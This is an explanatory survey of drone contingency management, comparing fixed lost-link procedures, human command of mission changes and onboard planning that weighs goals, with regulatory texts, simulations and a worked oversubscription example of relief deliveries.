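The strongest case for preparing a response in advance is a lost link, because nobody on the ground can send the aircraft a new plan. The link may weaken, drop out and come back several times, so the procedure needs a time limit after which the link counts as lost. A short limit triggers the procedure during brief interruptions, while a long one leaves the aircraft flying with nobody in command. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere, according to Sakakeeny and colleagues.

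When the time runs out, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert controllers that it has lost its link. It then usually stays on its current route for a set period to give controllers and other pilots time to react. After that, it may continue to its destination, divert or fly a holding pattern, depending on the procedure. If the link comes back, the remote pilot and the controllers agree on how to return the aircraft to its plan.

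Usach Molina and Vila Carbó (2020), in *Reconfigurable Mission Plans for RPAS* (remotely piloted aircraft systems), propose a much more detailed flight plan. Drones often have to leave their planned routes, and authorities may require them to fly autonomously after losing the link, so the plan should specify all possible routings and behaviours, and algorithms can reconfigure the route during the flight. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the responses to lost link mainly try to restore it, by climbing or by returning to the previous waypoint where it still worked. Climbing can help if a hill blocks the signal, and turning back can help if the aircraft has flown out of range. Neither would repair a broken radio on board, so the plan must still specify how the flight ends if the link never returns.

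Operators and manufacturers have not always used the same procedures for drones that lose their control link. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a project for the research organisation MITRE, found that these differences made drones less predictable to controllers and argued for standard procedures. In 2023 the US standards body RTCA published such a standard, DO-400. Under DO-400, an arriving aircraft that loses its link flies to the last point controllers cleared it to or, if it is already on a published arrival route, completes that route. It then goes to the starting point of the approach listed in its flight plan, follows the approach and lands. Unmanned Airspace reported in *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* that the FAA still had to consider DO-400 formally before it could become official guidance.

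Sakakeeny and colleagues at NASA tested such procedures in a simulation of Fort Worth Alliance Airport, a busy cargo airport in Texas. They replayed about 4,700 flights recorded on the morning of 18 January 2022 and added drones modelled on the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo plane. The drones made 99 flights, eleven on each of nine routes, and no lost link was restored. On four routes the drones continued with their flight plans, on four they followed the lost-link procedure, and on one they took a detour around the busiest airspace.

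For each drone, the team counted the other aircraft that came within 1,000 feet vertically and either 5 or 3 nautical miles horizontally. The recorded aircraft could not react, so the counts indicate how many aircraft a controller or pilot would have had to move, and not how many near-collisions to expect. These are the medians:

| Arriving from | Route | Within 5 miles | Within 3 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
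| Lubbock (north-west) | Flight plan and lost-link procedure (identical) | 4 | 3 |
| Austin (south-west) | Flight plan | 6 | 2 |
| Austin | Lost-link procedure | 4 | 3 |
| Little Rock (north-east) | Flight plan | 6 | 3 |
| Little Rock | Lost-link procedure | 4 | 3 |
| Shreveport (south-east) | Flight plan | 7 | 5 |
| Shreveport | Lost-link procedure | 8 | 6 |
| Shreveport | Detour | 4 | 3 |

The procedure did worst for drones from Shreveport because it sent them straight over Dallas Fort Worth International, one of the world's busiest airports. Controllers would have known exactly where each drone was going but would still have had to clear a path through their most crowded airspace. The detour halved the number of conflicts. The table covers only eleven flights per route on a single morning, and the number of conflicts on a single route could range from zero to eight depending on when the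 drone flew, so the smaller differences mean little.

In a follow-up study, *Risk-Aware Routing for Uncrewed Aircraft Contingency Management*, Bulusu, Dimitrova and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on the fixed procedure. They used past traffic to estimate the chance of meeting another aircraft in each part of the airspace around Fort Worth, then computed routes that balanced this risk against distance. These routes led to fewer conflicts overall than DO-400 and were shorter in most cases. However, they did not account for weather or airspace restrictions, and a drone could still fly directly over the international airport.

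Supporters of fixed procedures can accept this result, because an operator could compute such a route before take-off, have it approved and give it to controllers. If the aircraft instead used the latest traffic forecast to choose a route after losing the link, controllers would need another way to learn which one it had chosen.

### A delivery to a wind turbine

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the energy company EnBW have applied fixed procedures to a whole mission. *Offshore Wind Farm Delivery with Autonomous Drones* (Schopferer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for an uncrewed helicopter that would carry up to 200 kilograms of parts from the mainland to a turbine. The researchers wanted a designer to be able to specify and validate the procedures beforehand, and they wanted to avoid the expense of having a person constantly supervise each drone.

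When the wind farm operator gives the drone permission to enter, the operator also commits to stopping the turbine. The turbine then transmits its rotor speed and the direction its housing is facing. The drone's software lets it leave its waiting loop and land only once the rotor has slowed below a set limit. Depending on the procedure, the housing may also have to be at right angles to the wind, so that the drone can abort a landing by flying into the wind and climbing quickly.

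The drone has a fixed number of attempts to land. During each one, the software keeps checking that the clearance still holds and that the drone is following its landing path closely enough. If either check fails, the drone flies back to a safe position and tries again. Schopferer and colleagues write these instructions as a behaviour tree, a branching set of checks and actions that the software works through in a fixed order many times during the flight. When an action fails, the software tries the next fallback listed in the tree.

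If the drone can't deliver, it can still only return home or, as a last resort, ditch. Before take-off, planners reserve enough fuel for the return flight, since the drone would not normally refuel at the wind farm. A monitor on separate hardware can end the flight if the drone is about to leave its permitted airspace.

If the wind changes on the way out, the software can calculate a new route in about ten seconds, but it cannot write a new mission plan, so decisions about the goals stay fixed. Schopferer and colleagues present the design as a way to fit the parts together and do not claim that it is ready for certification.

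Nagarajan and Dauer worked on this system too, although they favour more onboard judgement for other missions. They see less need for it offshore, where designers know the decision points in advance.

### Normal, abnormal and out of control

European regulators also expect operators to plan for problems before a flight. For many drone operations that need authorisation, operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), added SORA version 2.5 to the agency's guidance and kept version 2.0 in force.

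UK CAA's *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) methodology* (2024), a consultation text from the Civil Aviation Authority that adapts version 2.5, sets out three states:

| State | Space | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The flight volume, which covers the planned flight | Standard operating procedures |
| Abnormal but in control | May include the contingency volume, a margin around the flight volume | Contingency procedures |
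| Loss of control | Inside or outside both volumes; an aircraft that leaves them should come down within the ground risk buffer | Emergency procedures |

An aircraft that drifts from the flight volume into the contingency volume is in an abnormal state, and the crew must start a contingency procedure to bring it back. If that fails, or if the aircraft approaches the outer edge of the contingency volume, the crew must start an emergency procedure before it crosses that edge. SORA requires operators to write these procedures in advance, but the crew may carry them out with or without automation.

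"Loss of control" here means losing control of the operation, which can happen even when the aircraft is flying normally. Activating a flight termination system counts as loss of control even if the aircraft never leaves its permitted volume. EASA's *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021) similarly treats flight termination as an emergency measure, not a standard contingency measure, and warns against assuming that the aircraft will come down inside the planned volume.

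For the wind farm drone, planned waiting loops would be part of normal operations, and ditching would be an emergency. Returning home looks like a contingency procedure, but the UK text also counts the start of an "automatic failsafe" as loss of control, so the classification may depend on how the authority interprets the term. The classification matters because SORA sets a maximum rate for loss of control. According to EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), that limit determines how strict the requirements are for the operator's organisation and staff and for the drone's design and production. An operator who relied on flight termination for ordinary problems would struggle to stay within the limit.

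### Where fixed responses fall short

Nagarajan and colleagues object that today's predefined procedures don't take the mission's goals into account. For example, a drone supplying three villages may detect people in the first drop zone. If it can only return home, the other two villages get nothing, even though it could have reached both. Some procedures call for an immediate emergency landing or flight termination, with no attempt to save the aircraft.

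Supporters can reply that this is a fault of short tables. An operator could add a row that tells the drone to skip a blocked drop zone and continue to the next. *U-Space Contingency Management Based on Enhanced Mission Description* (2024) compares giving each flight one alternative landing site with giving it several, each valid for a certain period. An operator can arrange either before take-off. But someone has to write and test every additional option, and a table cannot rank the villages by need if nobody knows the need until the drone arrives. The objection is therefore stronger in disaster relief than at the wind farm.

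Another objection, from Nagarajan and colleagues, is that a response the operator can predict may still surprise the other airspace users it is supposed to help, who may not know that the drone has lost its link. If it suddenly climbs to regain the signal, a pilot above it will see an unexplained manoeuvre. George Mason University researchers built a simulation to estimate how often a controller would recognise a lost link before the aircraft's first manoeuvre, and showed that procedures can be compared this way.

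Standard procedures, the 7400 code and the period of straight flight all reduce the surprise, at least for controllers. They do less for a pilot who is flying by sight without help from air traffic control and has to spot the drone. The warning also comes late, because the ICAO proposal lets the drone fly for four minutes without a usable link before it changes its code. This is a reason for the drone to stay on course rather than climb or turn back, even if it then takes longer to regain its link.

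The hardest problem for this view is that faults can occur together. Suppose the drone loses its link on the way to B and then measures wind above its limit. It should fly to C according to the lost-link row, but return to A according to the storm row. The developer can settle this by ranking the storm first, but controllers who have seen the 7400 code will expect the drone at C. The five triggers in the table can form 26 combinations of two or more, and twenty triggers could form more than a million, without counting differences in the order in which they occur or the stage of the flight.

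Usach and colleagues accept that handling a second alert while responding to the first is unfeasible in most cases. They recommend gentle responses, with limited turns and climbs, to prevent further problems, and expect that a new problem will often lead to flight termination. This gives every combination of alerts a known outcome without a list of them all. But it loses some aircraft that a pilot might have saved, and it works only where there is somewhere safe to crash, which disaster-relief flights may not have.

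### What the table prescribes on the way to B

Suppose the drone's link is working when the authority closes the airspace over the motorway accident. At 10:58 the drone comes within 5 kilometres of the closed zone and begins to circle. If the helicopters leave at 11:05, it continues and lands at B at about 11:47, in time for the clinic. If the zone is still closed at 11:08, it diverts to C, even if the rescue crews expect to leave at 11:10 and waiting would allow it to land at B at 11:52. If the storm pushes the wind above the aircraft's limit at any point, the drone returns to A. No row allows a flight through the closed zone unless the authority has approved that exception in advance.

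The operator could save more deliveries by adding a second motorway crossing to the plan, with its own approval and a rule for when to use it. Before take-off, it could also ask the clinic how late the medicines may arrive. Supporters of fixed procedures would welcome both changes, because people would still make the decisions before the flight.

Suppose the link fails at 10:50 and the accident happens at 10:53, so the drone never receives notice of the closure. It changes its code at 10:54, stays on its route for five minutes and turns towards C at 10:59, a minute before it would reach the motorway. If the link had failed two minutes later, the drone, following the same rule, would have flown over the accident at 11:00 and turned away at 11:01.

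A better rule, modelled on the wind farm case, would forbid the drone to cross the motorway without a recent clearance. A drone without a link would stay on the near side and fly to C, if C is on that side. But the clinic would go without its medicines whenever the link failed before the motorway, even when the road was clear.

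## The case for leaving mission changes to a person

Under the contingency table, the drone turns towards C at 11:08, even if the rescue crews expect to leave the motorway at 11:10. A remote pilot who knew when the crews expected to leave would probably wait the two minutes. Cases like this are one reason for leaving mission changes to a person. The other is the principle that changing a mission is an act of command, for which a person must answer because a machine can't.

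### Control and command

Blanks and colleagues want to keep separate two kinds of authority that the pilot of a conventional aircraft holds. Control authority is the power to steer the aircraft and carry out tasks, while command authority is the power to decide what the flight does. An airline captain who switches on the autopilot hands over control but stays in command. The captain can take back the controls at any moment and remains accountable for what the autopilot does.

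Blanks and colleagues think software may one day take over all the duties of the "pilot flying", the person who handles the controls, but they do not think it follows that software can also replace the pilot in command, who may depart from established rules in an emergency. US law gives that power only to the pilot in command, not to the operator as an organisation. They find the same distinction in a 2023 EASA opinion, which they quote as stating that "a human is always in command".

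On the flight from A to B, holding a steady height and circling near the motorway are matters of control. Flying to C instead of B is a matter of command, because the clinic will then go without its medicines. Deciding to continue towards B as the storm approaches is also a matter of command, even though no goal changes.

Supporters of this view can therefore accept a great deal of automation. The software may fly the whole route, avoid other aircraft and work out the options, as long as a person chooses among them.

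### Who answers for the choice

Suppose the operator lets its software choose, and the software sends the drone to C. In Blanks and colleagues' terms, the software had the authority to decide and the responsibility for completing the task. But when the clinic rings to ask where its medicines are, only the operator can answer. The software may have logged its reasons, but nobody can suspend its licence, take it to court or expect it to feel the consequences. Like the NASA researchers, Blanks and colleagues conclude that accountability has to stay with people or their organisations.

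The next step in the argument is that whoever answers for a decision should make it. A pilot who has to explain a diversion has a reason to think carefully before ordering one. It would also be unfair to blame her for a diversion she did not choose and could not stop. DroneUp objects to replacing pilots with loosely defined supervisors out of a similar concern that nobody will know who was supposed to decide.

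However, operators already answer for work that they do not do themselves. Blanks and colleagues give the example of an airline that sends its aircraft to an outside company for maintenance but remains accountable for making sure the company follows approved procedures. By the same logic, an operator could delegate mission changes to software and answer for the results, and Blanks and colleagues accept that it could do so through procedures approved by the regulator. Accountability therefore requires a person or a company to answer for the decision, but it does not by itself require a person to make that decision at 11:08.

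Supporters can reply that a maintenance company employs people who notice when the instructions do not fit and call the airline. Instructions for overhauling an engine are also far more complete than any instructions about whose delivery matters most. This reply is based on judgement rather than accountability, and it is the better argument for leaving the decision to a person. A pilot can call the police about the accident or ask the clinic whether noon matters, even if nobody thought of these questions when writing the plan. Experiments are needed to show how well pilots do this under time pressure.

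Blanks and colleagues leave open whether a pilot must exercise command during the flight or can do it beforehand by configuring how the aircraft will respond. If configuring counts, a contingency table is a set of commands given early, and the case for human control differs little from the case for fixed procedures. But most supporters of human control want the choice to be made by someone who knows about today's accident and today's storm.

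Blanks and colleagues also ask whether a pilot can command several flights at once, and whether someone who can never take direct control of an aircraft can still do a pilot's job. Designers and regulators have started to answer both questions in practice.

### Designs that keep a pilot involved

Santamaria Barnadas, Royo Chic and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona developed an early design for managing missions. *An integrated mission management system for UAS civil applications* describes their UAS Service Architecture Layer (USAL), a set of software modules that coordinates the aircraft's path with the work of its payload.

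In *Virtual Autopilot System for Helicopters UAV missions*, each module, or "service", has its own job. One deals with the autopilot, another manages the flight plan, and a third, the Flight Monitor, lets a person on the ground track the aircraft or command it in real time. The Flight Monitor can adapt its functions to the user, who may be a pilot, a central controller, a dispatcher or a maintenance engineer.

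USAL's designers expected many drones to loiter over areas that may change during the flight rather than fly from one point to another, as *An Assesment for UAS Traffic Awareness Operations* explains. The pilot's main job is then to look after the commercial, scientific or security purpose of the flight. If the wind turned while a drone was mapping a forest fire, the pilot could decide which side of the fire to map next and command the aircraft to go there, while the USAL software coordinated the camera with the new path.

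USAL also runs the contingency procedures that Pastor and colleagues describe. These are prepared in advance, so the pilot does not have to invent a response to every fault.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a display designed at DLR for a fighter pilot who manages several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. Planning software gathers information and proposes optimised plans for all the aircraft, while the pilot defines the objectives, sets priorities, monitors progress and makes the decisions that call for human judgement. The researchers worked with several fighter pilots to find out what a pilot needs to know about a plan.

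A plan has too many properties to fit on one screen, so the team arranged them in five levels:

| Level | What the pilot can see |
|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success rate of the whole mission |
| 2 | How well the plan meets the objectives, and its level of risk |
| 3 | Problems with tasks, timing and resources; risk to the pilot's own aircraft, the drones and friendly forces; risk of a mishap |
| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight performance |
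| 5 | Physical components, such as the state of an engine |

The display always shows the top three levels, and the pilot can call up the other two. Icons are grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one.

In the team's example, eight drones are attacking an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The current plan's expected success rate drops, and the icons for tasks and for risk to the drones turn red. The software then proposes two alternative plans. The pilot can compare their ratings side by side, see on a map which drone would go to which target, and check when each task would happen.

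Ernst and colleagues consider the pilot's choice especially important when the software cannot identify a single best plan. A plan that is more likely to succeed may put more drones at risk than one that achieves less. They also want a person involved when a plan raises ethical questions. A cargo operator faces a similar choice between delivering late and taking a greater risk of losing the aircraft. The team suggests that ground control stations could use the same kind of display.

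The software still strongly influences the outcome, because it determines which plans the pilot sees and how they score. In one of the team's illustrations, a plan that meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk has an overall success rate of 40%. The team describes the overall figure as a sum of the two measures but does not give a formula. The numbers fit a simple average of 60% for the objectives and 20% for safety. If that is the formula, a plan that met every objective at 100% risk would score 50% and look better than the current plan's 40%. A pilot in a hurry who looked only at the overall figure would be relying on weights someone else chose.

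The team has not yet evaluated this version of the display with fighter pilots. In earlier studies of similar displays, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately, but choosing well between two plans is harder than spotting a red icon.

### What current rules reserve for people

UK policy comes close to the principle EASA stated. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024), every uncrewed aircraft must be under the command of a remote pilot, defined as a human being who either works the flight controls or monitors an automatic flight and can change its course at any time. One remote pilot may be responsible for several aircraft, but the operator must first show that it has dealt with human factors, such as what the displays show and how people communicate.

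The authority also requires all drone systems to be deterministic, meaning they always respond to the same data in the same way. It therefore considers no current system autonomous in the dictionary sense of being free from external control. It distinguishes instead between "highly automated" systems, which wait for a person to confirm an action, and "high authority" systems, which choose an action and carry it out alone.

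How much the software may decide on its own can change during a flight. In clear airspace, with no high ground nearby, designers can leave every change of flight plan to a person. If the aircraft is about to hit something and the pilot has no time to react, it must be able to deal with the danger by itself. The authority also says that designers have to plan for a lost link, which may require the aircraft to act alone too. This fits the division between strategic changes and tactical responses quite well, because the pilot has the first say unless there is no time, in which case the software acts.

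The same document sets out six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 3, a person supervises and steps in when necessary. At level 4, the remote pilot no longer receives flight information and sees only whether the flight is meeting its objectives. At level 5, people give high-level directions but cannot intervene. These levels describe how the technology may develop and do not grant permission to use it. No one involved in a level 5 flight would meet the current definition of a remote pilot, whereas EU law already has the term "autonomous operation" for such flights.

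Using force is a much graver decision than changing a mission, but under US military policy a person may still make it some time before the machine acts. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. Commanders can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and for what purpose to use a weapon. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them.

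Together, these texts reserve the following decisions for people:

| Decision | Who makes it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start, conduct or end a flight | The operator, which may be a company | US definition of operational control |
| Depart from a rule in an emergency | The pilot in command | US general operating rules |
| Step in and change the aircraft's course | The remote pilot | UK Civil Aviation Authority |
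| Break off a flight that may endanger others | The remote pilot | UK Civil Aviation Authority |
| Let a drone fly close to an emergency response | The emergency personnel responsible | UK Civil Aviation Authority |
| Use force | Commanders and operators, with "appropriate" judgement | Directive 3000.09 |

Two details weaken this list's support for the view. First, US aviation law counts companies as persons, as Blanks and colleagues note, so a rule that gives a decision to a "person" does not always give it to a human being. Second, none of the civil rules in the table requires a person to choose which delivery to drop. They give the remote pilot the power to step in, so they support a human veto more clearly than a human choice. A pilot who watched the software choose C, agreed with it and did nothing would still meet the UK definition.

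### Part 108 and the end of hand flying

The United States may move in the other direction. Under the proposed Part 108, flight coordinators would replace remote pilots and would not fly by hand. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the proposal's preamble, which rules out pedals, sticks, yokes, throttles and the joystick controllers that hobbyists use. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or touchscreens, but only to give simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading.

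A coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the make and model of aircraft in the previous 12 months, but no medical certificate. Some flights might have no coordinator, since the FAA writes that operators would use coordinators "if necessitated by the aircraft design". DroneXL points out that an aircraft could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer decided it did not need a coordinator and the FAA agreed.

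The FAA's reasoning starts from pilots' duties, which developed around a person in the cockpit who looks out for other aircraft, talks to air traffic control and watches the instruments. Automation is taking over more of this work, and a drone has nobody on board who could take charge if the automation failed. The industry has therefore come to rely more on technology and less on human intervention for safety. The FAA also argues that drones and their uses vary too much for one pilot certificate or training programme to suit them all.

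Part 108 would move some of the responsibility for safe flight "from humans to systems and from individuals to organizations". Individuals would remain accountable for their own actions, but the FAA would hold the company operating the aircraft liable for unsafe outcomes, much as an airline answers for its maintenance contractor. This ensures that someone is accountable, but it does not satisfy people who want the accountable person to make the decision as well.

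The proposal keeps a person in command. According to DroneXL, its preamble makes the operations supervisor the "final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all the company's drones, the same phrase existing US law uses for the pilot in command of a single aircraft. But a supervisor with a hundred drones in the air could hardly consider each diversion, so most of these decisions would fall to coordinators, written procedures or software. The manufacturer would also have a hidden influence through the controls it designs. If its touchscreen has a button for "return" but none for "wait another five minutes", the coordinator can't choose to wait.

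Many operators object to losing manual control. Vic Moss, who heads the Drone Service Providers Alliance, told the trade publication Commercial UAV News that he needs to be able to take over a drone "if something goes wrong". His example was following construction equipment 3,000 feet away, which he can do today under a waiver. According to DroneXL (2025), the Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, objects that the simplified controls would prevent a person from taking over when satellite navigation fails. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the comments, reports fears that the rule would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground operators who depend on skilled pilots.

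Emergency services have a related problem. Scott Shtofman of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), an industry body, told Commercial UAV News that the proposal assumes drones will mostly keep to a planned route. Firefighters and other first responders often know which area they will fly in but not exactly where they will be at a given time. Shtofman encouraged them to tell the FAA why they need more manual flying. Bill Irby, chief executive of the drone company EagleNXT, expected the final rule to allow it.

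These critics have a commercial interest, since many of them fly by hand under waivers that Part 108 would replace. Their objections are also more about steering the drone than deciding its mission, and a coordinator can order it to C without a joystick. But a drone that cannot determine its position cannot follow that order, while a person able to steer by the camera might still save it. The critics' point about satellite navigation therefore matters to anyone who wants a person to have the last word, even if that person rarely touches the controls.

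The FAA has not yet settled any of this. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the agency had missed its 7 December deadline. As of 8 December, the rule was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal regulations. AUVSI called for the FAA to publish the rule immediately, while the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, wanted the agency to issue a supplementary proposal and take comments on it first.

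### What a person would decide on the way to B

At 10:58 the drone begins to circle, as it would under the contingency table. The software needs no permission for this. It alerts the remote pilot and shows her the options: keep circling, take the longer route, divert to C or return to A. For each, it gives the arrival time, remaining energy and latest forecast.

The pilot calls the police, who expect the helicopters to leave at 11:10. The drone has enough energy to wait, and the storm is still some way off, so she lets it keep circling after 11:08, when the table would have sent it to C. The helicopters leave on time, and the drone lands at B at 11:52.

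If the police had said 11:30, the drone would have reached B at about 12:12. The pilot can't waive the clinic's deadline, but she can ask the clinic to. The clinic might accept the delay, or it might prefer to have the medicines back at A, where a van could collect them. As the customer, the clinic makes that choice, while the pilot decides whether the flight is safe.

She also cannot open the closed airspace. Under the UK rules, she must keep the drone away from an emergency response, including one at a road accident, unless the emergency personnel responsible give permission. She could ask them to let the drone through between helicopter movements. If they refuse, she has to wait, take the longer route or give up the delivery. Afterwards, she and the operator can explain to the clinic what they knew and why they made their decision.

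All this depends on the radio link. If it fails at 10:50, the pilot can't send the drone information about the accident or make decisions for it, and the drone follows its lost-link procedure to C. All she can do is review that procedure before take-off. If a storm is forecast near C, for example, she might choose A as the fallback for that day.

A pilot may be looking after five drones when a storm arrives, and each might need a phone call, a look at the forecast and a decision within the same ten minutes. An operator that leaves mission changes to the pilot would have to limit the number of drones per pilot to what one person can handle on a stormy day, and so give up some of the savings from sharing a pilot.

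## The case for letting the aircraft weigh its own goals

Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the aircraft should be able to change its own mission because people on the ground may lack a reliable link, an up-to-date picture of the drone's surroundings, or the time to compare all the alternatives. Any one of these gaps can prevent a good decision. A pilot whose radio link has failed cannot decide anything for the aircraft, and a pilot looking after five drones in a storm may not reach the fifth decision in time. After a flood, a pilot may have a good link and only one drone to look after, but be working from a map drawn before the water rose.

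Underwater vehicles face this problem in an extreme form. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2018), in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles*, explain that these vehicles can exchange data with their operators only before and after a mission. During the mission, they have to manage their own time and battery, and a mistake can result in the loss of the vehicle. They cite Autosub2, a research vehicle lost under an Antarctic ice shelf. Drones usually have a better connection, so the comparison fits best where the link is poor.

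Deciding on board is faster, but the decision may be worse. According to *Low-Altitude Agentic Networks* (2026), computers on the ground can run a stronger model, but its answer may arrive too late to be useful, or not at all. A model on the aircraft responds quickly but may not cope with an event outside its current task, and a hasty decision that nobody has checked can carry an error into the rest of the mission.

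### A ceiling on independence

Nagarajan and colleagues use ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that rates a system by the complexity of its missions, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. They place wind farm delivery low on the first two scales and regional cargo in the middle. Humanitarian aid ranks highest on both and also needs almost complete independence.

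An aircraft that cannot decide which goals to give up must rely on someone on the ground whenever it cannot meet them all. Better route planning does not remove this limit. A drone may find the quickest way round a storm and still be unable to judge whether the delivery is worth the detour.

This is close to being true by definition, and it does not show that anyone should want more independence. The case for it has to come from the missions. Flights with several drop zones already exist, and Wings For Aid has been demonstrating them in Africa with the World Food Programme. If one zone is blocked, the drone could serve the others first and come back, or it could wait there until staying longer would endanger the drone itself. The better choice depends on how much each delivery matters, but most of the research that Nagarajan and colleagues found on choosing tasks is about dividing them among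 a fleet.

Military practice offers an answer to the objection that changing a mission is an act of command. Under "mission command", a commander explains the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates choose how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies the idea to an invented case in which an uncrewed ground vehicle enters an area without communications. The vehicle compares its options with the commander's intent and chooses a detour that nobody had approved. The commander notes that the vehicle has exceeded its risk threshold, but approves the detour because it serves the mission. A civil operator might accept a machine that acts on a stated purpose. It is harder to accept one that may loosen its own limits, because such limits give other people little protection.

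### Generating, evaluating and executing plans

Nagarajan and colleagues divide the work of the onboard software into three functions. One of these, plan generation, produces plans that satisfy the operator's goals and constraints. At the motorway, the plans might be to wait, go round, divert to C or return to A. The software has to choose tasks and their order from a list, and also find a continuous flight path that depends on wind and on what the aircraft can do. It has to solve these problems together, because a schedule that looks fine on the list may be impossible to fly. The operator should still be able to change the plan by hand.

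Plan evaluation scores each plan for mission success and for the aircraft's survival. If two plans achieve every goal but only one keeps an alternate landing site within reach, that one ranks higher. Plan execution then starts the chosen plan, alters or interrupts it when necessary, and ends it safely. It also has to allow tactical responses, such as gliding when the engine fails.

An earlier design, in Gunetti's *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (2011), divided the work similarly among three software agents: one plans, one carries out the plan, and a mission manager checks it, deals with fuel problems and can modify the objectives. One test scenario near Detroit adds an objective during the flight, cancels another and then changes the landing airport, and the software makes a new plan each time. But the ability to replan does not protect the mission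 from bad instructions. Gunetti reports that if a user enters an impossible objective, such as one added 3,000 seconds into the mission with a deadline of 2,500, the software detects an error but still generates a flight plan, which cannot be correct.

Small onboard computers can do at least part of this work. In *On-board multi-objective mission planning for unmanned aerial vehicles*, Wu, Campbell and Merz (2009) planned the delivery of a medical package to a remote place. Their system combines fuel, flight time, weather, terrain, airspace class and the paths of other aircraft into a single score for each cell of a grid. A standard search method then looks for the route with the lowest total score. Wu and colleagues report that this quickly produces plans close to the best possible. Nagarajan and colleagues regard it as the existing work closest to what they want, but it plans a route to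 a single given destination and cannot choose between destinations or consider where else the aircraft might land.

*A Novel MDP Decomposition Framework for Scalable UAV Mission Planning* (2025) covers more of the choice between goals. After each event, the drone can commit to a goal, ask for repairs, return to recharge or evade a threat. The method treats the results of these actions as uncertain, so the same decision may lead to different faults or threats. However, it does not model time explicitly, which makes it a poor fit for deliveries with deadlines, such as medicines that a clinic wants by noon.

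An aircraft that weighs its own goals still needs a fixed procedure to fall back on if its planner takes too long. In *Multi-Objective UAS Flight Management in Time Constrained Low Altitude Local Environments*, Narayan, Campbell and Walker give the software a limited time to decide. If it hasn't found a solution by then, the aircraft must enter a safety state.

### Choosing deliveries on a limited budget

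When a mission contains more goals than the aircraft can afford, choosing among them is called oversubscription planning. The usual example is a Mars rover whose battery cannot power every experiment the scientists want, as *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) notes. The planner receives a starting state, a list of possible actions, a cost for each action, a value for each goal and a budget. It looks for the sequence of actions that achieves the highest total value without exceeding the budget. In symbols, it chooses a set of goals S to

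maximise Σ vᵢ over the goals i in S, subject to cost(S) ≤ b,

where vᵢ is the value of goal i and b is the budget.

Take a relief drone that serves three villages from a camp. It collects one load at a time, and the camp has no charger. The aid agency has given the three drops values of 10, 6 and 5. The round trips cost 60, 45 and 40 units of energy, so all three would take 145, but a battery fault leaves the drone with 90. These are its options:

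| Villages served | Energy | Value | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 60 | 10 | Yes |
| Second only | 45 | 6 | Yes |
| Third only | 40 | 5 | Yes |
| Second and third | 85 | 11 | Yes |
| First and third | 100 | 15 | No |
| First and second | 105 | 16 | No |
| All three | 145 | 21 | No |

An aircraft that adds up the values serves the second and third villages, for a total of 11. Under strict priority, it serves the first village, for a value of 10, and the 30 units it has left are too few for either of the others.

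The better answer depends on what the numbers mean. If they count households without food, the sum gives a sensible result, because 11 households are more than 10. If the 10 stands for insulin and the other two numbers for blankets, the agency probably never meant two loads of blankets to outweigh the insulin. It could prevent this by raising the insulin's value above 11, but, as with any weighted sum, it would have to foresee the combination.

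The energy needed for each trip is also only an estimate. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014) deals with rovers that use an unpredictable amount of power, and makes the choice of goals depend on how much is left. In the example, the drone could fly to the second village and then go on to the third only if it still had 40 units. Suppose a headwind might increase the energy used on the trip to the second village from 45 units to 55. The drone would then have 35 units left and would have to stop there, with a total value of 6. If p is the chance of the headwind, the average value of this plan is 11 − 5p. Flying to the first village instead is certain to achieve a value of 10, provided that trip stays within 90 units, so it is the better choice if the chance of a headwind exceeds 20%.

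Some researchers prefer not to give goals numerical values. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) distinguishes hard goals, which every plan must achieve, from soft goals, and lets a user explore which soft goals exclude each other. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) explains that the planner does not know which combination of goals the user would prefer, so it should return every plan except those whose goals are only part of what another plan achieves. For the relief drone, this leaves two plans, the first village alone or the other two together, and a person can choose between them without having to invent values for the villages.

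That requires someone to be available, though, and the argument for onboard decisions is about situations where nobody is. The agency could make the choice before take-off for each likely budget, which would take a few minutes for three villages. For twenty, there would be far too many combinations, and values would be the practical way to tell the software what the agency wants.

### Cutting down an approved plan

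An authority that has approved one plan may not want the aircraft to make a new one in flight. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya, 2026) offers a compromise in which software can delete actions from an existing plan but can't add or reorder them. The paper gives the example of space operations, where staff may prefer to skip a task rather than send a spacecraft an unverified sequence of commands.

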